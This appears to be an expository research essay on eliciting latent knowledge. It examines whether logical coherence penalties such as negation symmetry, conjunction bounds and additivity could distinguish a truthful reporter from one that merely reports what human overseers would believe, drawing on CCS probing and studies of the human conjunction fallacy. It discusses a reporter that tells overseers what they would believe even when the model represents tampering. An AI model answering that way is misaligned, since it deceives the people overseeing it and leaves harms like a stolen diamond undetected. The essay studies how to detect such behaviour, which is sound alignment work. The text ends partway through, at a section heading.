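# Whether logical coherence constraints can rule out a reporter of human beliefs

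## The two reporters and the check by negation

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a machine-learning model to report what it represents about the world, including facts that the people training it cannot see. Training a model to answer questions usually means rewarding answers that people judge correct, and a model can earn that reward simply by predicting those judgments. Checking its answers for logical coherence might expose this. True statements are consistent with each other, so a model that answers from something other than the truth may eventually contradict itself, and people can notice a contradiction without knowing the right answers. Whether the check works depends on how consistent human beliefs are, and on how consistent an imitation of them could be made.

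### A diamond and a camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate the problem with a hypothetical building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. It has too many sensors and actuators for a human to operate, so an AI operates it. One part of that AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that will follow. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage they would approve.

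Some of those actions protect the diamond. Others let a thief take it while the camera still shows a diamond, because someone has put a fake on the pedestal or tampered with the camera. These outcomes look alike on the screen, but the predictor's calculations for them must differ somewhat, because it has to account for the tampering to predict correctly that the picture will stay the same after a theft. Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on extra cameras, which would catch some of these plans, because a capable enough system might find others that fool any set of sensors humans install.

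Christiano and colleagues instead propose a reporter, a second output on the predictor that reads its internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Two quite different reporters could do this. To compare the two, they suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows mark what depends on what. The human's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net may have no such variable, only one for each point in space that records what is there.

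The truthful reporter, which the 2021 report calls the direct translator, finds the diamond among those points and converts its position into the human's terms. It gives the answers that the model represents as true. The human-belief reporter, or human simulator, takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, feeds them through a copy of the human's net, and gives the answer that a person watching the screen would reach. The report describes the first as filling in what the human *should* believe and the second as filling in what the human *would* believe.

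"True", "what the model represents as true" and "what humans believe" are three separate things that are easy to confuse. The table covers four situations for the sentence "the diamond is in the vault".

| Situation | True? | Model represents it as true? | Humans believe it? | Truthful reporter | Human-belief reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
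| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No | No | No |
| A thief fools the camera | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A thief fools the camera and the predictor | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row shows that a truthful reporter can give a false answer, because it reports what the model believes and the model can be wrong. The two reporters give different answers only in the third row, which is the dangerous case. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal definition of what a model "knows". They rely on clear cases like this row, where the model predicts correctly only because its calculation takes the tampering into account.

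Researchers still use the distinction outside the original thought experiment. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define honesty formally with causal diagrams and contrast honest answers with answers that humans would evaluate as true. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a training method for language models and still uses the 2021 names for the two reporters.

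### Why the labels do not help

The natural way to train a reporter is to start with scenes that people fully understand. A weak AI runs the vault, any tampering is obvious, and people write down the right answers. The hope is that the reporter will keep answering honestly when the scenes get harder to understand.

But scenes like these fill only the first two rows of the table. Both reporters match every label in those rows, so they get the same loss (the number that training is meant to reduce), and the data favours neither.

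Adding scenes from the third row makes the problem worse. The labeller sees only the screen and writes "yes", which counts against the truthful reporter and in favour of the human-belief reporter. Ordinary labelling mistakes have the same effect, because a good enough simulation of the human reproduces them. In a sense the human-belief reporter is the correct solution to the problem as posed, because it computes how humans produced the labels.

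Christiano and colleagues also consider having the person who tampered write the label instead. This catches a reporter that copies the watcher at the screen, but not one that uses human concepts to draw the best conclusions available from the footage and the actions. The operator's trick was a human idea, so a sufficiently thorough human-style reasoner would think of it too. Such a reporter gives wrong answers only when the tampering relies on something that no human understands, and no human can label those scenes.

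### Searching without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used no labels. They had a similar worry, that a language model that learns to imitate human writing may repeat human errors, and one that learns to please human raters may produce errors the raters cannot detect. So they looked for truth inside the model. Truth, they argued, has "consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". If that is right, one can search the model for something with those properties and expect to find truth, or something close to it.

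The search needs a probe and some contrast pairs. A language model processes text by computing lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small function that turns these numbers into an answer, so it is a very simple reporter. A contrast pair is a question with each of its two possible answers attached, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one is true, and the search doesn't require anyone to know which.

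Burns and colleagues ran both texts through the model and recorded the activations at the last token, the final piece of text. These activations differ partly for the uninteresting reason that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, they averaged the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtracted that average from each, then did the same for the "No" texts. The probe takes a weighted sum of what is left, adds a constant, and maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Its output, written p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text, is meant as the probability that the text is true.

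Contrast-consistent search (CCS) chooses the weights that make the following loss as small as possible:

negation term = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence term = [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

CCS loss = the average, over all pairs, of negation term + confidence term

Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". These add up to 1.1 instead of the required 1, so the negation term is 0.1² = 0.01. The smaller number is 0.2, so the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04. The total loss for the pair is 0.05, mostly from the confidence term. To get a single answer, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which are 0.9 and 0.8 here. The result is 0.85, which counts as "yes".

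The loss needs both terms because a constant probe can minimize either one alone. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything satisfies negation symmetry perfectly but carries no information, and the confidence term penalizes it by 0.25 per pair. A probe that outputs 0 for everything has a confidence term of zero, but the negation term adds a penalty of 1 per pair.

Only the negation term is a coherence constraint, though. Burns and colleagues suggest reading the confidence term as a second one, the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false. That reading is strained, because someone who has not seen how a coin landed can accept that it landed either heads or tails and still give each a probability of 0.5. A reporter that gives a statement 0.7 and its negation 0.3 is also coherent, but the confidence term adds 0.09 to its loss.

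The loss is also symmetric. Swapping the outputs, to 0.2 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No", again gives a loss of 0.05. CCS therefore sorts answers into two groups without determining which group is the true one. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling scored better. They also sketched a way to identify the true group without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" must give a false sentence and joining them with "or" a true one. They did not build this into the loss, and they listed further consistency constraints as future work.

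### What the 2022 result measured

Burns and colleagues tried the method on six language models of the time and ten datasets, covering tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews, identifying the topic of a text and common-sense reasoning. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for any bias towards one answer. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%, which serves as a rough ceiling. (All three averages leave out T0, because its training had included nine of the ten datasets.) Compared with asking directly, CCS raised accuracy from 58.8% to 71.5% for T5 but lowered it from 64.3% to 62.1% for RoBERTa.

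The news in 2022 was that an unlabelled search could do this well. It is less clear how much of that performance came from negation symmetry. Burns and colleagues also tried a cruder method, which takes the difference between the activations in each pair, finds the direction along which those differences vary most, and splits the answers along that direction. This method has no negation term and still averaged 70.1%, so most of the performance seems to come from the contrast pairs themselves.

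A further experiment came closer to the original worry. Burns and colleagues put a string of absurdly wrong answers before each question to see whether the model would answer wrongly too. For one model, UnifiedQA, the accuracy of direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the CCS probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. So the probe detected something that the model's output did not show. It is hard to conclude more, because a string of correct answers had much the same effect, and the odd format may have caused the drop.

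None of these tests covers the third row of the table. They use questions that people can answer, and they score agreement with the accepted answers. On such questions, a truthful reporter and a human-belief reporter would give largely the same answers, and so get similar scores. An accuracy of 71.2% is evidence that the probe found something related to truth, but not evidence about which of the two reporters it resembles.

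### Beliefs have negations too

Negation symmetry does not separate the two reporters either. A person who gives 0.9 to "the diamond is in the vault" will normally give 0.1 to its denial, so a faithful simulation of that person incurs no penalty on the negation term. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), a re-examination of CCS, points out that one would expect this consistency from any two-valued variable, not just truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can reach the lowest possible CCS loss.

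Farquhar and colleagues also added a line to film reviews saying that a character, Alice, thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. The CCS probe then tracked Alice's stated opinion instead of the review's sentiment, which is the kind of error at issue here. The researchers caution that the probe may be following her belief, or may only register whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matches the word at the end of the text.

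There is other evidence that belief and truth are separate features, and that a probe could find either. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) warns that a truth probe may pick up how commonly people hold a belief, or what a person mentioned in the text would believe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained one probe to separate true statements from false ones, and another to separate falsehoods that people of a past era believed from falsehoods they did not. The two directions were nearly at right angles, which makes them easy to tell apart in principle. But symmetry under negation alone does not favor the truth direction over the belief direction.

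Logical coherence requires more than negation symmetry. Suppose a person gives 0.9 to "the diamond is in the vault", 0.9 to "the camera is working", and 0.6 to both together, with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 for the three denials. Each pair adds up to 1, so the answers satisfy negation symmetry, but they are still incoherent. Each simple sentence has a 0.1 chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false cannot exceed 0.2, and the two together must get at least 0.8. These answers would fail a check on compound sentences, whether they came from the person or from a reporter that copied them exactly.

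Farquhar and colleagues doubt that this goes far enough. They expect added constraints to remove trivial distractions, but they also expect powerful models to represent what other agents believe, and these representations to be naturally consistent in the same ways as knowledge. Christiano and colleagues considered a broader family of checks, in which humans look for inconsistencies across a reporter's answers in many different situations. They similarly suspected that a bad reporter could learn to look consistent, though they called their own argument "very far from watertight". Human belief can be as symmetric under negation as truth is, which leaves the question of whether a richer logic would expose a reporter of human beliefs.

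## Writing the constraints as penalties

To use a coherence constraint in a search, one has to turn it into a penalty, a number that is zero when the answers satisfy the constraint and grows as they depart from it. CCS has such a penalty only for negation. The other constraints have to exclude the many unwanted sets of answers that satisfy the negation constraint.

### What negation alone permits

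Farquhar and colleagues' result applies to any feature h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the true answer is yes, whether most people would say yes, or whether the question contains the letter k. If a probe outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text, then by their Theorem 1 it has the lowest possible CCS loss, and its averaged answer to every question is h.

The proof only requires substituting these outputs into the loss:

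negation term = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence term = [the smaller of h and 1 − h]² = 0, because one of the two is always 0

averaged answer = ½ [h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h

Both terms are squares, so the loss cannot be lower than zero. With N questions, 2^N features have zero loss, and the loss does not distinguish between them. If the model and the humans are both certain about every question, the truthful reporter and the human-belief reporter are among these features.

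The theorem has limits. An actual CCS probe produces outputs strictly between 0 and 1, so its loss can approach zero but never reach it. The theorem also shows only that a suitable function exists. A weighted sum of activations may be unable to compute that function, or training may produce a different one.

A second theorem covers probes with outputs between 0 and 1. For any probe and any set of questions, replacing both outputs on those questions with one minus their value leaves the loss unchanged. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The first pair adds up to 0.1 more than 1 and the second to 0.1 less, so the squared term is 0.01 in both cases, but the answer changes from yes to no. Choosing which questions to flip can therefore produce any pattern of answers at the same loss.

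Farquhar and colleagues had to repair the confidence term before they could prove this. The original term rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1, which biases the probe downwards. If a probe must give every text the same output k, its loss is (2k − 1)² + k², which is smallest at k = 0.4 rather than 0.5. The repaired term squares the smallest of four numbers, the two outputs and one minus each output. For the pair above, the repaired term is 0.1² = 0.01 both before and after the flip.

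### Compound sentences and the axioms of probability

Hänni, Laurito and colleagues (2023), in a request for comments titled *Possible ways to expand on "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision"*, wanted to drop the confidence term. They pointed out that probabilities don't have to be near 0 or 1, and that a probe trained without the term might capture real uncertainty. But dropping it again allows a probe that assigns 0.5 to everything, which they proposed to exclude with compound sentences.

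Take two sentences, A and B. Exactly one of "A and B", "A and not B", "not A and B" and "not A and not B" is true, so their probabilities must add up to 1. A probe that always answers 0.5 gives them a total of 2. Hänni and colleagues also suggested a stronger pair of requirements:

p(A) = p(A and B) + p(A and not B)

p(not A) = p(not A and B) + p(not A and not B)

These constraints are stronger because they tie the compounds to the simple sentences. Suppose a probe gives 0.25 to each of the four compounds, 0.9 to A and 0.1 to "not A". The four compounds add up to 1 and negation symmetry holds, but the compounds imply that A and "not A" each have probability 0.5. Each of the two equations is therefore off by 0.4, and the squared errors add up to 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 (own example).

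Their general aim was to search for something that satisfies the probability axioms. Most of what the axioms require follows from additivity, the first of the two equations above. This result comes from *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced as a draft by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász. Christiano later co-wrote the report on eliciting latent knowledge. The draft is about whether a formal language can describe its own probabilities, so it first has to define coherent probabilities.

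*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains the definition. Probabilities are coherent if one can put a weight on every world, with the weights adding up to 1, so that p(A) is the total weight of the worlds in which A is true. According to the draft, this is equivalent to three conditions:

1. p(A) = p(A and B) + p(A and not B), for every A and B.
2. Every tautology (a sentence that logic alone makes true) has probability 1.
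3. Every contradiction has probability 0.

Coherent probabilities meet the conditions because the worlds where A is true divide into those where B is also true and those where it is not, and because a tautology is true in every world and a contradiction in none. To show that any probabilities meeting the conditions are coherent, the proof builds a world at random. It goes through the sentences one at a time, adding each to a list with its conditional probability given the sentences already on the list, and otherwise adding its negation. Once every sentence is settled, the list describes a complete world, and A is true in it with probability p(A). The probability of building each world is the weight that the definition requires.

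Readers commenting on the walkthrough pointed out that the three conditions, taken literally, do not require p(A and B) to equal p(B and A). The walkthrough's author came to doubt that the conditions are sufficient.

A simple counterexample shows that the doubt is justified (own derivation). A reporter could keep two sets of weights, one for sentences that mention the diamond first and the other for sentences that mention the camera first. The three sentences in the additivity condition all begin with A, so the reporter uses the same set for all of them and the condition holds. Tautologies get 1 and contradictions get 0 under either set. Yet the reporter can give 0.8 to "the diamond is in the vault and the camera is working" and 0.3 to the same two claims in reverse order.

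The simplest repair is to require that logically equivalent sentences get the same probability. *Some technical remarks on topological aspects of the paper* similarly treats coherent probabilities as defined on groups of equivalent sentences. One commenter showed that this requirement makes the condition on contradictions redundant. If A is a contradiction, "A and A" and "A and not A" are both equivalent to A, so additivity gives p(A) = 2p(A), and p(A) must be 0.

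Probabilities must also not be negative, which the textbook chapter *8.1 Probability* lists as its first axiom. A CCS probe meets this requirement automatically.

### The constraints one by one

The usual rules follow from these conditions. For example, additivity gives p(A) = p(A and B) + p(A and not B). If A entails B, then "A and not B" is a contradiction and has probability zero, so p(A) = p(A and B). Additivity also gives p(B) = p(A and B) + p(B and not A), so p(A and B) cannot exceed p(B). A sentence is therefore never more probable than what it entails.

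"A and B" entails each of its parts, so it cannot be more probable than the less probable of the two. It also has a lower bound. Adding p(A) and p(B) counts the case where both are true twice and leaves out the case where neither is, so

p(A) + p(B) = 1 + p(A and B) − p(neither).

Since p(neither) is at least 0, p(A and B) is at least p(A) + p(B) − 1. These two limits are the Fréchet bounds.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten such rules to language models that predict future events. The table includes several of those rules and Bayes' rule, which Hänni and colleagues suggested adding. The penalties follow the pattern of the CCS negation term and differ from the scores that Paleka and colleagues used. The symbol [x]₊ means x if x is positive, and 0 otherwise.

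| Constraint | Requirement | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | p(A) + p(not A) = 1 | [p(A) + p(not A) − 1]² |
| Equivalence of A and B | p(A) = p(B) | [p(A) − p(B)]² |
| A entails B | p(A) ≤ p(B) | ([p(A) − p(B)]₊)² |
| Conjunction, upper bound | p(A and B) ≤ the smaller of p(A) and p(B) | ([p(A and B) − the smaller]₊)² |
| Conjunction, lower bound | p(A and B) ≥ p(A) + p(B) − 1 | ([p(A) + p(B) − 1 − p(A and B)]₊)² |
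| Disjunction, lower bound | p(A or B) ≥ the larger of p(A) and p(B) | ([the larger − p(A or B)]₊)² |
| Disjunction, upper bound | p(A or B) ≤ p(A) + p(B) | ([p(A or B) − p(A) − p(B)]₊)² |
| "And" with "or" | p(A) + p(B) = p(A and B) + p(A or B) | [left side − right side]² |
| Additivity | p(A) = p(A and B) + p(A and not B) | [left side − right side]² |
| Conditional probability | p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A) | [left side − right side]² |
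| Bayes' rule | p(A given B) × p(B) = p(B given A) × p(A) | [left side − right side]² |

The person who gave 0.6 to a conjunction that needed at least 0.8 would incur a penalty of 0.2² = 0.04.

The last two rows require a reporter that answers conditional questions, such as "Given that the camera has failed, is the diamond in the vault?" Their penalties are also weak when the condition is unlikely. Suppose a camera failure has probability 0.01. Changing the answer to that question from 0.1 to 0.9 changes the product of the two probabilities by only 0.008, which adds at most 0.000064 to the penalty of a reporter that was coherent before (own calculation). Tampering is often unlikely, so a reporter could be badly wrong about what follows from it with almost no added penalty.

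Checks on pairs of sentences can also miss an incoherence that involves three. Suppose a reporter assigns probability 0.5 each to the diamond being in the vault, in the robber's pack and in a van, and 0 to any two of these being true together. Every pair passes, because the lower bound for each conjunction is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. But the probabilities of claims that exclude each other cannot add up to more than 1, and these add up to 1.5 (own example).

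Compounds of three sentences would catch this case. A complete test checks whether any set of weights on worlds reproduces all the answers. Ten simple sentences require 1,024 unknown weights and thirty require more than a billion, so in practice a loss function will probably use a selection of penalties and let some incoherent reporters through.

### What conjunction excludes

Counting shows how much the penalty for conjunction adds (own derivation). Ten logically independent simple sentences have 45 pairwise conjunctions, which makes 55 sentences in all. In this example, the reporter answers only 0 or 1.

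Negation symmetry determines the label of each sentence's negation but doesn't relate the 55 sentences to one another, so 2⁵⁵ labelings are possible, about 36 quadrillion. If the reporter must also respect conjunction, the labels of the ten simple sentences determine the other 45, because "A and B" is true exactly when both parts are. That leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 labelings, or about one in 35 trillion.

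Each of the 1,024 remaining labelings is a world. Adding longer compounds cannot reduce their number, because every world satisfies every law of logic. Only a logical relation between the simple sentences can. For example, if one of the ten entails another, that rules out a quarter of the worlds and leaves 768. Many features unrelated to truth would fail these constraints. Whether a sentence contains the letter k, for instance, does not combine under "and" the way truth does. But if people hold definite and consistent opinions on all ten sentences, those opinions match one of the 1,024 worlds.

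The constraints exclude much less when a reporter gives probabilities. Suppose it answers 0.5 to all ten simple sentences and 0.25 to all 45 conjunctions. Each of the 55 answers can then move slightly up or down, independently of the others, and some set of weights on worlds will still produce the new answers (own derivation). When a reporter is unsure, the conjunction constraints limit its answers but don't determine any of them from the others.

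### Which group of answers is the true one

Conjunction can also settle, without any labels, which of the two groups that CCS finds is the true one.

Suppose A is true and B is false, so "A and B" is false. If a reporter swaps true and false everywhere, each sentence and its negation still get opposite labels, so the negation term does not change. But the reporter now labels A false, B true and "A and B" true, which breaks the rule for conjunction because a true conjunction cannot have a false part. In general, the swapped labels make "A and B" true exactly when at least one part is labelled true, which is the rule for "or".

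A reporter that swaps true and false incurs a large penalty. A coherent reporter might give 0.9 to A, 0.2 to B and 0.18 to "A and B". The swapped reporter gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.82. The probability of "A and B" can't exceed the 0.1 given to A, so it is 0.72 too high, and squaring that excess gives a penalty of about 0.52 (own calculation).

Only pairs with different labels reveal the swap. If A and B are both true, their conjunction is also true, and swapping the labels makes all three false, which is still consistent. So a data set needs pairs that join a true sentence to a false one, and combining sentences at random will produce plenty of them. The label-free method that Burns and colleagues sketched also relies on such pairs. The same test works on a reporter of human beliefs, where it identifies the group of sentences that humans believe.

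### Ignorance can be coherent

It is less clear whether compound sentences can replace the confidence term, as Hänni and colleagues hoped. Burns replied under their post that the confidence term did not seem quite right to him either. At first he was unsure whether "and" and "or" alone would rule out degenerate solutions, which are probes that satisfy the loss without carrying information. He later edited his reply to withdraw this doubt and wrote that the idea "has a reasonable chance of working". He still worried that the models of the time might handle compound sentences too poorly for a linear probe to use them.

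Compound statements rule out the simplest degenerate solution, a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. This probe makes the left side of the additivity equation 0.5 and the right side 1, for a penalty of 0.25. It also gives 0.5 to "the diamond is in the vault or it is not", which should get 1.

However, a slightly more elaborate probe, which puts equal weight on every world, passes. It assigns 0.5 to every simple sentence, 0.25 to every conjunction of two and 1 to every tautology (own example). Additivity holds because 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.25, and every other rule in the table holds because these values come from a single distribution over worlds. The probe needs no information about diamonds or cameras, only the form of a sentence, such as whether the word "and" appears. Burns's original doubt was therefore partly justified, since no further coherence constraint can exclude a probe that is already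 coherent.

The way the activations are prepared could still rule out a probe that gives equal weight to all worlds. Suppose we apply CCS's step of subtracting averages separately to simple sentences and to conjunctions. A linear probe's score, before it is converted to a probability, then has the same average in both groups. Equal weight on all worlds requires a score of 0 for every simple sentence and about −1.1 for every conjunction, which such a probe cannot produce (own derivation).

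But the same preparation would interfere with honest uncertainty. Hänni and colleagues proposed testing probes on sentences like "My next coin toss will land heads". A truthful reporter should give 0.5 to each of several such tosses and 0.25 to any two together, but the separate averages prevent these answers. Hänni and colleagues suspected that this kind of normalization might not make sense for plain statements. A preference for confident answers, whether in the loss or in the data preparation, will sometimes count against a reporter for being accurately unsure.

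### Rules that are not coherence constraints

Using [p(A and B) − p(A) × p(B)]² as the penalty for conjunction would replace two bounds with one equation. This penalty is correct whenever all the answers are 0 or 1. For answers in between, it is correct only if A and B are independent, meaning that learning one would not change the probability of the other, and logic does not guarantee that they are.

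Let A be "the diamond is in the vault" and B the equivalent claim "the vault contains the diamond". If the model is unsure and represents each as 0.5, a truthful reporter gives 0.5 to A, to B and to "A and B". The product of its values for A and B is 0.25, which is 0.25 below its value for "A and B", so the reporter incurs a penalty of 0.25² = 0.0625 even though its answers are coherent. To avoid the penalty, it would have to give 0.25 to a sentence equivalent to one it gave 0.5. Two mutually exclusive claims at 0.5 each incur the same penalty, because their conjunction should get 0, which is also 0.25 away from the product.

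For two equivalent sentences with probability p, this penalty is [p × (1 − p)]². It is zero at 0 and 1 and largest at 0.5, so it works as a confidence term (own derivation). Someone who removed the confidence term and then wrote conjunction this way would unknowingly restore it. The valid rule replaces p(B) with p(B given A), as in the table. If the reporter cannot answer conditional questions, the two bounds are a safe alternative.

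The same mistake is possible with modus ponens, the rule that lets one infer B from A and "if A then B". Here "if A then B" means "not A, or B". When every sentence is simply true or false, A, "if A then B" and "not B" are never all true, but a correct reporter can give all three probabilities above zero. If A and B are heads on two separate fair coin tosses, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.5, so penalizing the square of the smallest would give a correct reporter a penalty of 0.25. The constraint on probabilities should instead be that p(B) is at least p(A) + p(if A then B) − 1. In this example that lower bound is 0.25, and the reporter's p(B) of 0.5 meets it.

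### "Or" and "if" in ordinary language

The formulas assume that the reporter understands a compound sentence as a logician would. English does not always cooperate.

"A or B" can mean that at least one is true or that exactly one is. Suppose A and B each have probability 0.9 and are both true with probability 0.85. Then at least one is true with probability 0.95, but exactly one with probability 0.10. If the model takes "or" as exclusive, a truthful reporter answers 0.10. The table's rule requires at least 0.9, so the penalty is 0.64, even though the reporter's answers don't contradict each other (own calculation).

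"If" is harder because it has two readings. Suppose the camera has failed with probability 0.1, and the diamond would be safe in 30% of such cases. Most people would give "if the camera has failed, the diamond is in the vault" a probability of 0.3, which is the conditional probability. Read as "the camera has not failed, or the diamond is in the vault", the sentence has probability 0.93, because it is false only in the 7% of cases where the camera has failed and the diamond is gone. If the constraint uses one reading and the model uses the other, the difference looks like incoherence.

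One way around this is to write the constraints using only "and" and "not". Additivity needs no other connectives, and "at least one of A and B" can be written as the denial of "not A and not B". These sentences are clumsy but harder to misread. Hänni and colleagues also wanted to move from question-and-answer pairs to plain statements, which combine more naturally.

The compounds can also be faulty. Paleka and colleagues had a language model write theirs, then used another model call to reject sets without the intended logical structure, such as those with a "negation" that did not quite negate the original. They ranked pairs of questions by relevance to avoid conditional questions about unrelated events, such as a company's value given that a distant country's rice harvest grows.

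### How large a penalty should be

Squared error is a convenient but crude measure of incoherence. Suppose one reporter gives a sentence and its negation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.89 and 0.01. Both totals are 0.1 away from 1, so both reporters incur a penalty of 0.01. But the second reporter's answers are arguably more inconsistent, since its probability for the sentence implies odds of about 8 to 1 in the sentence's favour, while its probability for the negation implies odds of 99 to 1. Paleka and colleagues made this objection to earlier scores that grew in proportion to the error, and it also applies to squared error.

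They proposed treating the answers as prices in a betting market. A trader who knows only how the sentences are logically related bets against them, and the penalty is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee however things turn out. Coherent answers allow no such profit. For a sentence with probability p and a negation with probability q, the formula is

penalty = −2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

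This gives about 0.01 for 0.5 and 0.6, the level at which they count a check as failed, and about 0.057 for 0.89 and 0.01 (own calculation from their formula). The profit is in the same unit for every constraint, so we can add the penalties for negation, conjunction and the rest without choosing a weight for each. With squared errors, someone has to choose how heavily to weight a violation of additivity relative to one of negation, because the probability axioms do not supply those weights.

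A loss function also penalizes violations of only the constraints it contains. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts a model's answers so that bets against them can't make a guaranteed profit on chosen kinds of consistency check. Its answers became more consistent on those checks but not on kinds the adjustment left out, and its forecasts became no more accurate. Anyone training a reporter on some of the constraints would do well to hold out others for testing.

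## Scoring real human opinion against the constraints

A constraint penalizes a reporter of human beliefs only if the beliefs it copies violate that constraint. Psychologists have tested whether human beliefs violate such constraints, and their best-known results concern conjunction.

### Linda the bank teller

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave participants a description of a fictitious woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and, as a student, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Participants then judged the probability of statements about her, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer statement cannot be more probable than the shorter one.

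In one version, 142 undergraduates saw only these two statements and chose the more probable one, and 85% chose the longer. In another version, people ranked eight statements, including these two. Of the undergraduates with no background in statistics, 89% ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. So did 85% of the doctoral students in decision science, who had taken several advanced courses in probability.

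Tversky and Kahneman explain this by proposing that people judge probability by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist but not like a bank teller, so adding feminism makes the statement fit her better. Another group of students ranked the same statements by how closely Linda resembled a typical member of each category, and their average ranks correlated at 0.98 with the average ranks for probability. When Linda was described only as "a 31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the rule.

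Participants may have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make their answers coherent. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman asked 119 people to rate each statement separately from 1 to 9, a format that gives no reason for that reading. The bank teller averaged 3.5 and the feminist bank teller 5.6. Tversky and Kahneman also tested practising physicians on lists of symptoms. For a patient with a blood clot in the lung, one list included an unusual symptom, partial paralysis, both as its own item and combined with a typical one, shortness of breath. Across five such problems, the physicians ranked the combination above the unusual symptom 91% of the time. Of the 62 physicians who answered a follow-up question, 60 said they had not taken a listed symptom to be the patient's only one.

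But the wording matters a great deal. The table compares some versions of the Linda problem with a question about a health survey, in which people estimated how many men had had a heart attack and how many were over 55 and had had one.

| Task | Participants | Broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linda: choose the more probable statement | 142 | 85% |
| Linda: choose which statement to bet on | 60 | 56% |
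| Linda: rate both, graduate students with statistics courses | 64 | 36% |
| Heart attacks: estimate percentages | 147 | 65% |
| Heart attacks: estimate numbers out of 100 men | 117 | 25% |
| The same, after also estimating the number of men over 55 | 360 | 11% |

Tversky and Kahneman point out that they designed their problems to produce errors, so these rates do not show how common the errors are in general. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, review later experiments that controlled for misreadings of "and" or "probability", and report violation rates between 10% and 50%. The rates were typically 20% to 40% when the questions asked about frequencies.

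Costello and Watts also analysed answers to more ordinary questions. Eighty-three people estimated how often the weather in Ireland is cloudy, cold, "cloudy and cold", "cloudy or cold", and so on, for twelve pairs of conditions. In 49% of cases they gave the "and" sentence a higher probability than one of its parts, and in 51% they gave the "or" sentence a lower probability than one of its parts. These questions contain no misleading description, so a reporter that copied an individual's answers would often break the rules even on everyday subjects.

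### What the error costs

Suppose someone gives "Linda is a bank teller" a probability of 0.2 and "Linda is a feminist bank teller" 0.4. The conjunction exceeds its upper bound by 0.2, so the penalty is 0.2² = 0.04. The betting-market score of Paleka and colleagues is about 0.049, nearly five times the level at which they count a check as failed (own calculation). Asking one more question can raise the total penalty. If the same person gives "Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist" 0.05, the probabilities for the two kinds of bank teller add up to 0.45 instead of 0.2, and the additivity constraint adds a penalty of 0.25² = 0.0625.

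If a search keeps the CCS confidence term, assigning 0.2 to "bank teller" and 0.8 to its negation also adds 0.04 to the loss. The loss then penalizes honest uncertainty about one sentence as much as it penalizes the conjunction fallacy.

### Believing every page but not the book

People can also break the constraints for good reasons. An author who has checked every statement in her new book may believe each of them. But readers found mistakes in her earlier books, so she also believes this one contains at least one false statement. Each of these beliefs is reasonable, yet they cannot all be true. Philosophers call this the preface paradox.

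Her penalty depends on whether she can answer with probabilities or only with 0 or 1. For n sentences, the lower bound on the probability of the conjunction is the sum of their probabilities minus (n − 1). If the book has 100 statements and she can answer only 0 or 1, she gives 1 to each statement and 0 to their conjunction. The lower bound is 100 − 99 = 1, so the penalty is 1² = 1, the largest possible. If she can answer with probabilities, she might give 0.99 to each statement. The lower bound is then 99 − 99 = 0, so she can give the conjunction 0.37, roughly its probability if the errors are independent, and her penalty is zero (own calculation).

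The contradiction therefore comes from rounding. A truthful reporter would produce the same contradiction if the model were 99% sure of each of 100 facts, so a penalty of this kind is not evidence that a reporter is giving human beliefs. Checks on pairs of statements would not detect the contradiction in either case, because the author believes every pair.

### Three judges and their average

So far, this section has considered one person's opinions. A reporter trained on many people's labels has no single person to imitate, and a group's opinions can be either less or more coherent than those of its members.

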